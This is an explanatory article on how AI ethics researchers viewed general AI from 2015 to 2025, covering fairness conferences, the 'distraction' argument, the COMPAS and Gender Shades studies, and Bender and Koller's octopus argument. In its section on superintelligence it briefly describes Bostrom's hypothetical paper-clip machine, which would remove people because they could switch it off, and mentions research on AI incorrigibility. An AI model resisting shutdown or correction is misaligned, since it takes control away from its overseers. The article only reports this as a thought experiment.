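# How AI ethics researchers' views on general AI changed, 2015 to 2025

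## Who are the AI ethics community, and what counts as their stance on general AI?

The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates who study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people and society, whether it is fair and transparent, and how to hold its makers and users responsible. Most of them focus on present harms, meaning damage that deployed systems already do, such as when a hiring program marks down women or a benefits system wrongly cuts off a disabled claimant. Since about 2015, members of the community have also argued with outsiders and one another about general AI, or machines whose abilities carry over from one kind of task to many. In the mid-2010s, several of the community's best-known figures called that subject a distraction. After ChatGPT and similar chatbots spread from late 2022, some researchers rejected the idea of general AI more firmly than before,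 while others began to study powerful general-purpose systems.

### The institutions

The AI ethics community has no membership list, so the easiest way to find it is through its meetings and institutes. One of the earliest institutes is Data & Society, founded by the technology scholar danah boyd (Data & Society, *danah boyd*). It marked its tenth anniversary in 2024 (Data & Society, *Organizational Strategy*, 2025), and it studies the social, political and economic effects of automation and AI in order to influence policy.

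The research meetings began on 12 December 2014, when Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas ran a workshop named *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, or FAT/ML, at the machine-learning conference now known as NeurIPS. President Obama had ordered a review of "big data" that year, and the reviewers had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even where nobody intended it. In response to that warning, the organisers asked how a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) can stay accurate once its designers remove discriminatory bias, which formal definitions of fairness make sense, and how an outsider can test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy. They had employment, healthcare, education and policing in mind, and the systems each made one kind of decision.

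The workshops grew into a full conference on 23 and 24 February 2018, at New York University's law school. The organisers announced over 450 attendees, 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials in a press release on the ACM FAccT site. The conference was called FAT*. Sebastian Benthall, in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, explained the asterisk as a wildcard, meaning that the conference covered more than machine learning. It affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, in 2019, and was renamed FAccT right after the 2020 meeting. One of the two best-paper awards in 2018 went to a case study of a risk score that helps hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen reports of child maltreatment.

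Three weeks before FAT*, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) opened in New Orleans with a rather different crowd. It was one of the two main ethics conferences, and general AI was a respectable topic there from the first day. AIES sold out at over 300 registrations, according to *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018). Its call for papers listed "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" beside fairness and transparency. Its sponsors included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, both concerned with threats to humanity's survival, according to the AIES *Program Guide* (2018). The opening event was a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence", and the next morning a session on value alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values) ran directly before one on bias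 and fairness.

Two further institutes gave the community much of its public voice. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, launched the AI Now Institute at New York University on 15 November 2017. In NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, Crawford said the risks of AI lay in decisions about who gets insurance, who gets pulled out of line at the airport and who gets out of jail. Timnit Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, a year after Google ousted her as co-lead of its Ethical AI team. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) comes closer than the other founding documents to a position on general AI. In it, Gebru complained that people had elevated AI "to a superhuman level", which made it look inevitable and beyond anyone's control.

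The AI safety community is a separate network whose members work to keep advanced AI reliable and under human control, many of them because they fear a catastrophe. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace its ideas to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI as a threat to human existence, and note that critics object to its ties with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a blog post by a long-time member, dates the name "AI safety" to around 2015, later than the concern itself, and describes it as an effort to make the subject respectable by including problems such as preventing self-driving car crashes. The post adds that people at the time also classed AI ethics as "short-term safety", although the two fields were almost entirely separate.

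### Narrow systems, general systems and AGI

A program that scores defendants' risk of recidivism is a narrow system because it can do only one task. It takes facts about a defendant, such as age and earlier arrests, and estimates how likely that person is to offend again. An auditor can compare the scores with what the defendants later did and check whether the errors fall more heavily on one group.

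A chatbot, by contrast, runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and that its makers then adapt to many uses. The same chatbot can summarise a case file, translate a letter to the court, write computer code and, if a clerk asks, guess at a defendant's risk, even if its makers never specified any of these uses. Such a model is called a general-purpose model or foundation model, and abilities that carry over to many kinds of task are called general capabilities. A chatbot is harder to audit because there is no fixed list of decisions to check.

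None of this amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical or future system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. More precise definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten mental abilities worth ten points each. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. By this definition, a model can have broad abilities and still fall well short of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a system as AGI if it can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level.

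The choice of definition matters a lot. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates are 69 years apart, though the two milestones sound nearly the same to a layman. Some of the public disagreement about AGI has also been about definitions. When a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model in 2023, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). Definitions don't explain all disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, working from the same data and the same definition, often reach very different conclusions.

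Two other terms, existential risk and longtermism, come up constantly in the dispute. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Writers often switch between these meanings; *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that the "doom" to which experts attach probabilities can be extinction, a wider existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Longtermism is the view that benefiting people in the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Concern about existential risk often accompanies longtermism, but neither requires the other. Someone who cares only about people alive today still has a reason to fear extinction, since it would kill them.

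### Four questions in place of one

"Does general AI matter?" sounds like a single question. It contains at least four:

1. Is human-level general AI near?
2. Do today's models already have broad abilities?
3. Should researchers attend to such abilities now?
4. Does talking about general AI do harm?

These questions have to be settled in different ways. Whether human-level AI is near is a question for forecasters, while whether current models have broad abilities can be tested. What researchers should attend to depends partly on values, because time and money are scarce. The claim that talk of general AI does harm is about how newspapers, funders and legislators respond to such talk, so the claim could be true or false regardless of whether AGI is near or even possible.

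People who confuse these questions misunderstand each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) give an example in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a paper at AIES. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument never depended on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men actually disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the risks today.

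Prunkl and Whittlestone questioned the habit of sorting researchers into "near-term" and "long-term" camps. They found that the distinction combines four separate dimensions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far ahead their effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. For instance, a researcher might study today's narrow systems because of how they could affect inequality over fifty years. That work is near-term in capabilities but long-term in impacts, so it doesn't clearly belong to either camp.

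Survey results suggest that people answer such questions separately. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language software, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Of those who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding AGI should be a significant priority for the field, and 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards it. Many respondents gave mixed answers. Among those who did not think AGI should be a priority, 37% still saw significant progress towards it. Of all respondents, 23% thought AI could plausibly transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but rejected AGI as a priority.

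In that survey too, concern about discrimination was compatible with concern about catastrophe. Of all respondents, 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a disaster on the scale of nuclear war this century. The share was higher among women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%), and Michael and colleagues suggest that the record of harm to these groups may explain the difference.

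A researcher can change her mind on some questions about general AI and not on others. As an invented example, suppose Leila audits recidivism scores. In 2016 she thinks human-level AI is many decades away, sees no broad abilities in any existing system, has no wish to study them, and believes that talk of superintelligence draws reporters away from the courts. In 2023 her county's courts adopt a chatbot to summarise files, translate for defendants and draft bail reports. She tests it and finds it can do all three jobs, though badly in some languages. She now accepts that current models have broad abilities, and she spends her next grant on studying them. She still expects human-level AI to be decades off. The chatbot's salesman talked about AGI and never mentioned the error rate, so she is even surer than before that such talk does harm.

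A reporter who had called Leila in both years for a comment on hype would say she hadn't changed her mind about general AI, while a colleague who looked only at her publications would see a sharp turn. Both would be right, because they had in effect asked her different questions.

### What can serve as evidence

Real researchers seldom set out their answers as neatly as Leila, and each kind of record they leave is misleading in its own way.

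Collective statements, such as the one on AI harms and policy that the FAccT conference issued in 2023, show what a group was willing to say together in public on a particular occasion, which may differ from what its members think. Drafters write with legislators and reporters in mind, and members who disagree are more likely to keep quiet than publish a rival text. A demand that governments deal with present harms first is good evidence of priorities, but very little evidence of whether its supporters think current models have broad abilities.

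Conference papers come from many more people, but they rarely state a view on AGI. ACM's *Thought Provoking Research on Societal Impacts of AI* (2023) listed a selection of work from FAccT's 2023 meeting, held at the height of public excitement about chatbots. The selection covered early detection of Alzheimer's disease, the right to repair mobile apps, stereotypes in image generators and similar subjects, and the keynotes dealt with health algorithms, the power of predictions, digital labour and civil rights in employment. None of the listed titles was about AGI. A researcher who expects AGI within ten years may still write about hospital software, because that is where her data and training are, so not mentioning AGI does not show that researchers dismiss it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), who studied 3,555 ethics and safety papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, caution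 that their methods cannot fully capture what authors intend and may miss shifts that happen on social media.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count everything from FAccT and AIES as AI ethics. This rule is reasonable, and probably the only practical one for a study of that size, but it counts some AI safety work as ethics. The first AIES programme included "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework", which is about whether a machine that learns human values will let people correct it, a standard AI safety problem. Prunkl worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre known for its focus on extreme risks, when she and Whittlestone published at AIES. So a discussion of advanced AI in the AIES proceedings need not mean that fairness researchers had taken an interest in it.

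Surveys put the same question to everyone, but the three discussed here either sampled a different population or asked about a different topic. Michael and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers, most of whom do not work on ethics. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports on AI experts and finds the least concern about catastrophe among those who know least about AI safety. That result concerns machine-learning specialists, and we can't assume it holds for sociologists and lawyers, who may know the safety literature well and reject it. Bo and colleagues did survey 93 ethics and safety researchers, but asked about the value of research with human subjects, not about AGI. They also recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings the two communities together, so their sample is unlikely to include people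 who refuse to attend events with the other community.

Even well-targeted surveys can have low response rates and ambiguous terms. Michael and colleagues received answers from 327 researchers, about 5% of those eligible, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. They deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they preferred. This avoided a dispute over wording, but respondents who agreed with the same statement may have interpreted it differently.

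The remaining source is what individuals write and say under their own names. Essays, talks and interviews contain the clearest statements of position, with reasons and dates, and most of what anyone knows about the community's views comes from them. But the few famous people they feature may not represent the whole community. Editors call researchers whose opinions are already known and quotable, and someone with a mild or mixed view has little reason to write an essay about it. Even insiders can misjudge their field. Michael and colleagues asked NLP researchers to guess what share of their colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field. The average guess was 47%, but the true figure was 17%. An outsider who infers the AI ethics community's opinion from Gebru or Crawford should therefore not be very confident.

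The best evidence that a researcher changed her mind is a pair of dated texts in which she answers the same one of the four questions differently. A 2016 essay on whether AGI is near and a 2023 essay on whether companies exaggerate don't show a change of mind, however different they sound, because they answer different questions. A researcher who changed her mind quietly, by taking on a new project, may not have left such a pair.

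## What did fairness researchers say about general AI from 2015 to 2019?

### The alarm over superintelligence

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a best seller about machines far better than people at virtually every kind of thinking. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. If it became capable enough, it might turn everything it could reach into paper clips, including people. It would also have a reason to remove people because they could switch it off. In 2015 Stephen Hawking compared humanity to an anthill that engineers flood without noticing when they build a dam, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk also gave warnings, as Robert Hart recounted in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017).

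In January 2015 a group of technologists and AI experts published an open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI. It called for research on AI's effects on society, which was close to what fairness researchers wanted. Dubhashi and Lappin wrote in *AI Dangers* (2017) that the media had "grossly distorted" the letter into doomsday scenarios. So some of what fairness researchers objected to over the next few years was the press coverage, which was much more alarming than the letter.

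### The distraction argument

In a June 2016 essay for the New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, Kate Crawford, who would co-found AI Now the following year, complained that warnings about the "singularity", the point at which machines become smarter than humans, had attracted millions of dollars and a multitude of conferences. She called this "hand-wringing" "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", by which she meant sexism, racism and other discrimination in the algorithms that categorise people and choose the advertisements they see. She attributed the popularity of the warnings to the affluent white men who dominated the discussion. For them, she wrote, an "artificially intelligent apex predator" might be the biggest risk, but "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here".

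On 7 July Crawford and Meredith Whittaker chaired the first AI Now symposium, which New York University and the Obama White House presented together. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts attended a closed daytime workshop on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, followed by a free public event in the evening. The symposium's full title ended with "in the Near-Term", which NYU Law, in *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*, put at five to ten years. The report that followed had the same restriction in its title. A year later Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017) again limited *AI Now 2017 Report* to "our present and near future". These limits are weaker evidence than Crawford's essay, because people who advise a government on the next ten years can leave out superintelligence without thinking it impossible, or even unimportant.

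The fullest statement came that October in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, a comment in the journal *Nature* by Crawford and Calo (2016). Ryan Calo is a law professor at the University of Washington. The summary repeats the charge that fears about the future are "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems", but the full argument is more moderate. Crawford and Calo sorted existing responses to AI's social effects into three groups. Companies deployed systems and then complied with whatever rules or public outcry followed; designers tried to build users' values into products; and commentators ran thought experiments, such as the superintelligence that destroys humanity and the driverless car that must choose whom to kill. Crawford and Calo called all three valuable but insufficient, even together. They objected that the thought experiments frame the subject too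 narrowly. A debate about whom the car should hit, for example, does little to help decide whether to spend the money on public transport instead.

They proposed a fourth approach, which they called social-systems analysis. It draws on law, sociology, anthropology and philosophy to trace a system's possible effects on everyone it touches, at every stage from conception and design to deployment and regulation. One of their examples was a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most cases, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital automatically sent asthma patients to intensive care, so the training records rarely listed them as having needed further care, and the program learned to treat them as low-risk. To find the cause, an analyst has to know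 the hospital's rules as well as the data.

Another example came from Chicago, where police used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had found that the people it identified became more likely to attract police attention, but crime did not fall. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to examine the history of the police data, consult residents, and ask whether the police used similar techniques to find officers likely to commit misconduct. This method does not require the system to be narrow and could be applied just as well to a chatbot in a courthouse.

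Crawford and Calo had also helped to organise the workshops behind a White House report that appeared the same week, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council saw a "broad chasm" between existing systems and general AI, and agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", mainly because it thought the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems while investing in research on longer-term capabilities. It added that prudence called for some attention to harmful superintelligence.

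Calo returned to the subject alone. Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, wrote a guide for policymakers and gave its last part to the "AI apocalypse", because if the fear were correct every other policy question would hardly matter. He went through three ways in which AI might end humanity:

- A machine might kill people out of malice or to make room for itself. Calo regarded this as science fiction with almost no support in computer science.
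- A machine might kill people by accident while pursuing some arbitrary goal, like Bostrom's paper-clip maker. Such a machine would have to be primitive enough to hold one silly goal and advanced enough to outwit all of humanity, and Calo found the combination unlikely.
- A person or group might use AI to attack society. This worried him more, but he thought the path from there to extinction was narrow.

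The second of these is the weakest part of Calo's case, since Bostrom's point was that being skilled at reaching goals doesn't make a system better at choosing them. But Calo's conclusion didn't depend on it. He thought the strongest argument was opportunity cost, because AI posed many pressing problems in the very short term, and energy spent on a "quixotic existential threat" risked what Solon Barocas, a co-founder of the FAT/ML workshops, called an "AI Policy Winter". Calo had attended several events where established computer scientists took some version of the doomsday scenario seriously, and he conceded that even a remote chance of it deserved some attention.

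In a November 2019 talk, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that companies exploited real advances, such as the program that mastered the board game Go, to sell "AI" products that did not and could not work. One of his examples was software marketed as able to judge a job applicant from a 30-second video. He cited a survey in which the American public expected all jobs to be automated within about ten years. He said that this belief would warp policymakers' priorities if they shared it, and he thought this was already happening. He added that AI experts expected general AI in about 50 years, and that experts had a history of being too optimistic.

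Crawford argued that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from harmful products. Narayanan worried that inflated expectations led people to buy those products. Either effect could occur without the other.

Narayanan was sceptical of only some uses of AI. He divided all its uses into three groups. He saw genuine and rapid progress in perception, such as recognising faces or reading medical scans. He thought systems that automated judgement, such as spam detectors, were imperfect but improving. He called the prediction of social outcomes, such as who will commit a crime, "fundamentally dubious". He had an unusually good test of this last claim, in which researchers gave hundreds of competitors about 13,000 facts per family from a long-running study of children and asked them to predict how the children's lives would turn out. The best models hardly beat a simple formula with four variables.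 He called his claim falsifiable and promised to revise it if contrary evidence appeared. People downloaded his slides tens of thousands of times, according to *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*, far more than is usual for academic slides.

These statements come from a small circle, so they are poor evidence of what ordinary members of the field thought. Crawford wrote or co-wrote several of them, Calo advised both AI Now and FAT\*, and Barocas helped edit the 2017 AI Now report.

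### COMPAS and Gender Shades

Good evidence supported the claim that deployed systems were already doing harm. The most famous case is COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they arrived at the jail, and the software turned their answers into risk scores from 1 to 10. Courts there used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

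The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept those assessed before trial and matched them with court and jail records by name and date of birth, as it explained in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). It defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest. It calculated the error rates from the records of 7,214 defendants.

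| ProPublica's findings | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 5 or more, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Scored below 5, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those who scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

The first row shows the famous result that Black defendants who stayed out of trouble were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a score that marked them as risky. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* notes that Northpointe disputed the analysis. A defender of the tool can point to the third row, which shows that a high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups.

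Both sets of figures can be correct because the groups had different arrest rates. In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants had a new arrest, against 39% of white defendants. For any group, let *p* be the share with a new arrest, *v* the share of high scorers with a new arrest, and *s* the share of those with a new arrest who had scored high. The false positive rate, which is the figure in the first row, is then

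*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *s*.

For black defendants this comes to 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, and for white defendants to 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%. If *v* and *s* are the same for two groups but *p* is higher for one of them, that group must have a higher false positive rate, unless the score produces no false positives. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more in a bail hearing, because better programming can't settle it. This helps explain why so many fairness researchers studied COMPAS for so long.

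The data also had a flaw, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces to a mistake in applying the cutoff date. The mistake inflated the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes figures like those in the third row but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the well-known result still holds.

Narayanan pointed out that COMPAS used 137 pieces of information and was right about 65% of the time, while a formula that used only age and number of earlier offences was right about 67% of the time. He added that the records contain arrests rather than crimes, so some of the tool's apparent accuracy may come from predicting whom the police will arrest.

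Two years after ProPublica's investigation, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so a program could fail badly on darker-skinned women and still score well overall. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the large share of women in their parliaments and for the range of skin types. A dermatologist gave each person's skin a definitive label on a six-point medical scale.

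The programs made the most errors on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. With only two possible answers, random guessing would have an error rate of 50%. The companies could not blame bad photographs, because the portraits had steady lighting and the subjects were facing the camera. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that two labels are too few to describe gender. Mislabeling someone's gender is less harmful than jailing the wrong person, but they were concerned about what similar software might do elsewhere, since police were already using face recognition to identify suspects.

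Neither study was about general AI, and neither could show that it was far away. But the systems they examined, like most at the time, could each do only one thing. The National Science and Technology Council noted that the best error rate on a popular image-recognition test had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, against about 5% for people, and that the speed of progress had surprised experts. Yet a program that excelled at this test could not translate a sentence. Dubhashi and Lappin, who worked in Sweden on computer science and computational linguistics, explained that almost all the recent advances depended on large amounts of hand-labelled data, and that learning without labels remained an open problem. This was a fair description in early 2017, but the obstacle did not last long, because large language models later learned from unlabelled text.

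### Three reasons for one conclusion

The distraction argument rested on three reasons, which writers tended to combine: general AI was remote, present harms were certain, and the people who feared superintelligence were not the people AI was hurting. Both the *Nature* comment and Calo's guide quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that people worry computers will get too smart, when the real problem is that stupid computers are already in charge. The joke contains one claim about how capable computers are and another about where people already use them, and the second could be true even if the first were false.

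A researcher who ignored general AI only because she thought it was decades away would have had to reconsider if new evidence led her to expect it within ten years.

The certainty of present harms is a stronger reason, since nothing that happens in an AI laboratory can undo what COMPAS did in Broward County. But it supports the charge of distraction only if the attention or money given to superintelligence would otherwise have gone to work on bail algorithms. A billionaire's donation to superintelligence research takes no money from that work if the billionaire would otherwise have spent it on personal luxuries.

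Crawford's point about affluent white men concerns who decides what counts as a problem. It is reasonable to raise when a few rich people can get wide press coverage for their fears. But it fails as an argument about superintelligence, because a danger can be real even if only comfortable people have noticed it. It can support a demand to include a wider range of people in the discussion, and that demand would still be good if general AI arrived tomorrow.

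### Replies and dissenters

The main reply at the time was that an unlikely risk can still deserve priority. Hart noted in Undark that Bostrom's argument required only that an intelligence explosion, in which a machine rapidly improves itself, be possible and have enormous consequences. If there were a one in a thousand chance that AI would kill everyone, the expected toll would be 7.5 million deaths, based on the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, and few people would call a threat of that size a distraction.

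Dubhashi and Lappin answered that many disasters are logically possible, and that a sensible response requires both an estimate of the risk and an understanding of how it would come about. They wrote that scientists had both for climate change and gene editing but neither for superintelligence. Dubhashi and Lappin thought the probability of superintelligence was "exceedingly small" for the foreseeable future, though they welcomed recent papers that grounded safety concerns in actual machine learning. The present danger they named was mass unemployment. The distraction argument was popular well beyond the people who studied discrimination.

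The White House council's answer was probably better, because it didn't require an estimate of the probability. If the same policies are right in either case, there is no need to argue about the probability yet. This reasoning holds only if the policies really are the same, which is plausible for hiring experts or securing computer networks. It is less plausible for research on how to control a machine more capable than its makers, which people would be unlikely to fund unless they took the possibility of such a machine seriously.

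Hart also objected that nobody had offered evidence of any distraction. He thought Bostrom and others had more likely increased the attention and money available for AI's present problems as well. His example was the new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, whose $13 million came largely through the work of a sister centre that studied existential risk. One grant is weak evidence, but it was more than the other side had offered. Systematic tests came only in the 2020s.

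Researchers in the field did not all agree, as the mixed programme of AIES showed from 2018. The White House council had already said that fairness and safety were related technical problems, because in both, engineers try to avoid unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that they have succeeded. The pneumonia program illustrates the connection. It learned what was in its records and recommended something no doctor wanted, which is the same problem as the paper-clip machine's on a small scale.

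Some researchers later criticized the division between "near-term" and "long-term" work. People concerned with present harms had used the term "near-term" themselves, including in the title of the first AI Now symposium, but the division makes a disagreement about values and evidence look like one about dates. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh called the divide a mistake and argued that the connections between the two sets of concerns deserved more attention. In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone broke the distinction into four dimensions. They feared that it would discourage collaboration and lead people to neglect research areas that fit neither category.

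All four of these critics worked at centres in Oxford or Cambridge that studied the long-term future of AI. Their papers are evidence that people in that field wanted to work with fairness researchers, but not that Crawford, Calo or Narayanan had changed their minds. None of the three had published a retraction by the end of 2019.

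## Why did critics argue that large language models lacked general abilities?

By 2020 developers could adapt an early large language model, such as Google's BERT or OpenAI's GPT-2, to sort documents, answer questions or summarise articles. Researchers could no longer say that every AI system did only one thing, and anyone who still dismissed talk of general AI had to explain why this breadth did not amount to general ability.

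The best-known arguments that large language models lacked general abilities appeared in four papers from 2020 to 2022. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote three of them. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, was the lead author of two, including one with Bender. The papers dealt with what existing models could do, whereas earlier critics had argued mostly about how near human-level AI was and whether talk of it did harm. Evidence from later models could therefore disprove some of the papers' claims.

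### The octopus test

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a paper on natural language understanding, Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argued that a system that learns from text alone has no way to understand it. They objected to researchers and journalists routinely writing that language models "understood" or "comprehended" text.

They use *form* for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the movements of a speaker's mouth. *Meaning* is the relation between a form and what the speaker wants to achieve with it, which they call the communicative intent. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a particular window open, and the window is not part of the language. If *E* is the set of possible expressions and *I* the set of possible intents, meaning is a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*. In other words, it is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*)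 in which a speaker can use the expression *e* to convey the intent *i*. To understand *e* is to work out *i*. The argument then has three steps:

1. A language model learns only by predicting text, so it sees many examples of *e* and none of *i*.
2. Nobody can learn how the members of two sets pair up by looking at only one of the sets.
3. A language model therefore cannot learn *M*, however much text it reads.

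To illustrate this, Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus can make small talk without being detected, because such messages only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it replies with something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller wrote that the octopus would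 fail at this point, and that A would discover the deception if she survived.

Bender and Koller claimed that the octopus does not understand English, and separately predicted that its answers would reveal this. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle had imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Searle assumed that the man's answers would be perfect, but Bender and Koller didn't think the octopus's could be. People constantly have new things to say, so an octopus that didn't understand meaning would need to memorise infinitely many replies.

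Readers have disagreed about how much Bender and Koller's argument depends on the prediction. Julian Michael, who later led the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, called the island scenes "illustrative, not diagnostic" in his essay *To Dissect an Octopus*. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, reads the argument as claiming that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus. Bender and Koller's appendix supports Guerzhoy's reading, because they used it to test the prediction on a real model.

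Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a passage in which a man with some sticks asks a survivalist how to escape a bear. They printed the first five continuations rather than selecting the worst. In one, the survivalist told him to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They then asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Four completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and another gave no number. They concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system that learns only by predicting text.

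Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic failed almost at once. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, weeks before they presented their paper. It was a pure language model, and it could reliably add two-digit numbers after seeing a few worked examples. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics. The bear question was also a poor test because it didn't name the species, and the usual advice is to fight back against a black bear but play dead if a grizzly attacks. Later models answer correctly when the question names the species.

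A defender of today's chatbots can reply that they are not pure language models, because companies also train them on people's ratings of their answers and often on pictures. Bender and Koller said their argument did not cover systems with extra information of this sort. This defence is fair for GPT-5 but doesn't help GPT-3. GPT-3's greater size doesn't help either, because the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could listen for as long as it liked.

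### Can text alone supply meaning?

Critics continued to claim that language models lack understanding despite these results, partly because the claim is hard to test. Bender and Koller considered a program that learns to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without example translations. They admitted that high accuracy would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggested that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If critics can reinterpret every success this way, no performance can count as evidence against their claim. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) attributes the difficulty to a definition of understanding that excludes any system that handles only form. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues more broadly that critics of language models use nebulous words such as "understanding"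 carelessly.

Bender and Koller also cited research on how children learn language. Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it, and toddlers pick up a new word from someone who is attending to the same object, but not from a voice behind a screen. These findings are good evidence about children but much weaker evidence about machines, which learn differently and from far more words than any child hears.

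Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the definition itself. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from how it relates to other concepts. People can't learn what a prime number is by having one pointed out to them. They learn it from its connections with division, whole numbers and so on, and text is full of such connections. Three plus five is a similar case, which may be why it was such a poor example for Bender and Koller to use. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, researchers can't tell whether a model grasps meanings just from knowing its training data, and would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

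This reply is incomplete, because even theories that explain meaning through inference need some contact with the world, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out. For example, someone has to look at an animal and say "this is a cat". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 argument by Mandelkern and Linzen, who suggest that a model can get this contact indirectly. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having been near it because they belong to a community in which the name has a history, and a model that learns from the community's writing might be able to refer to it in much the same way.

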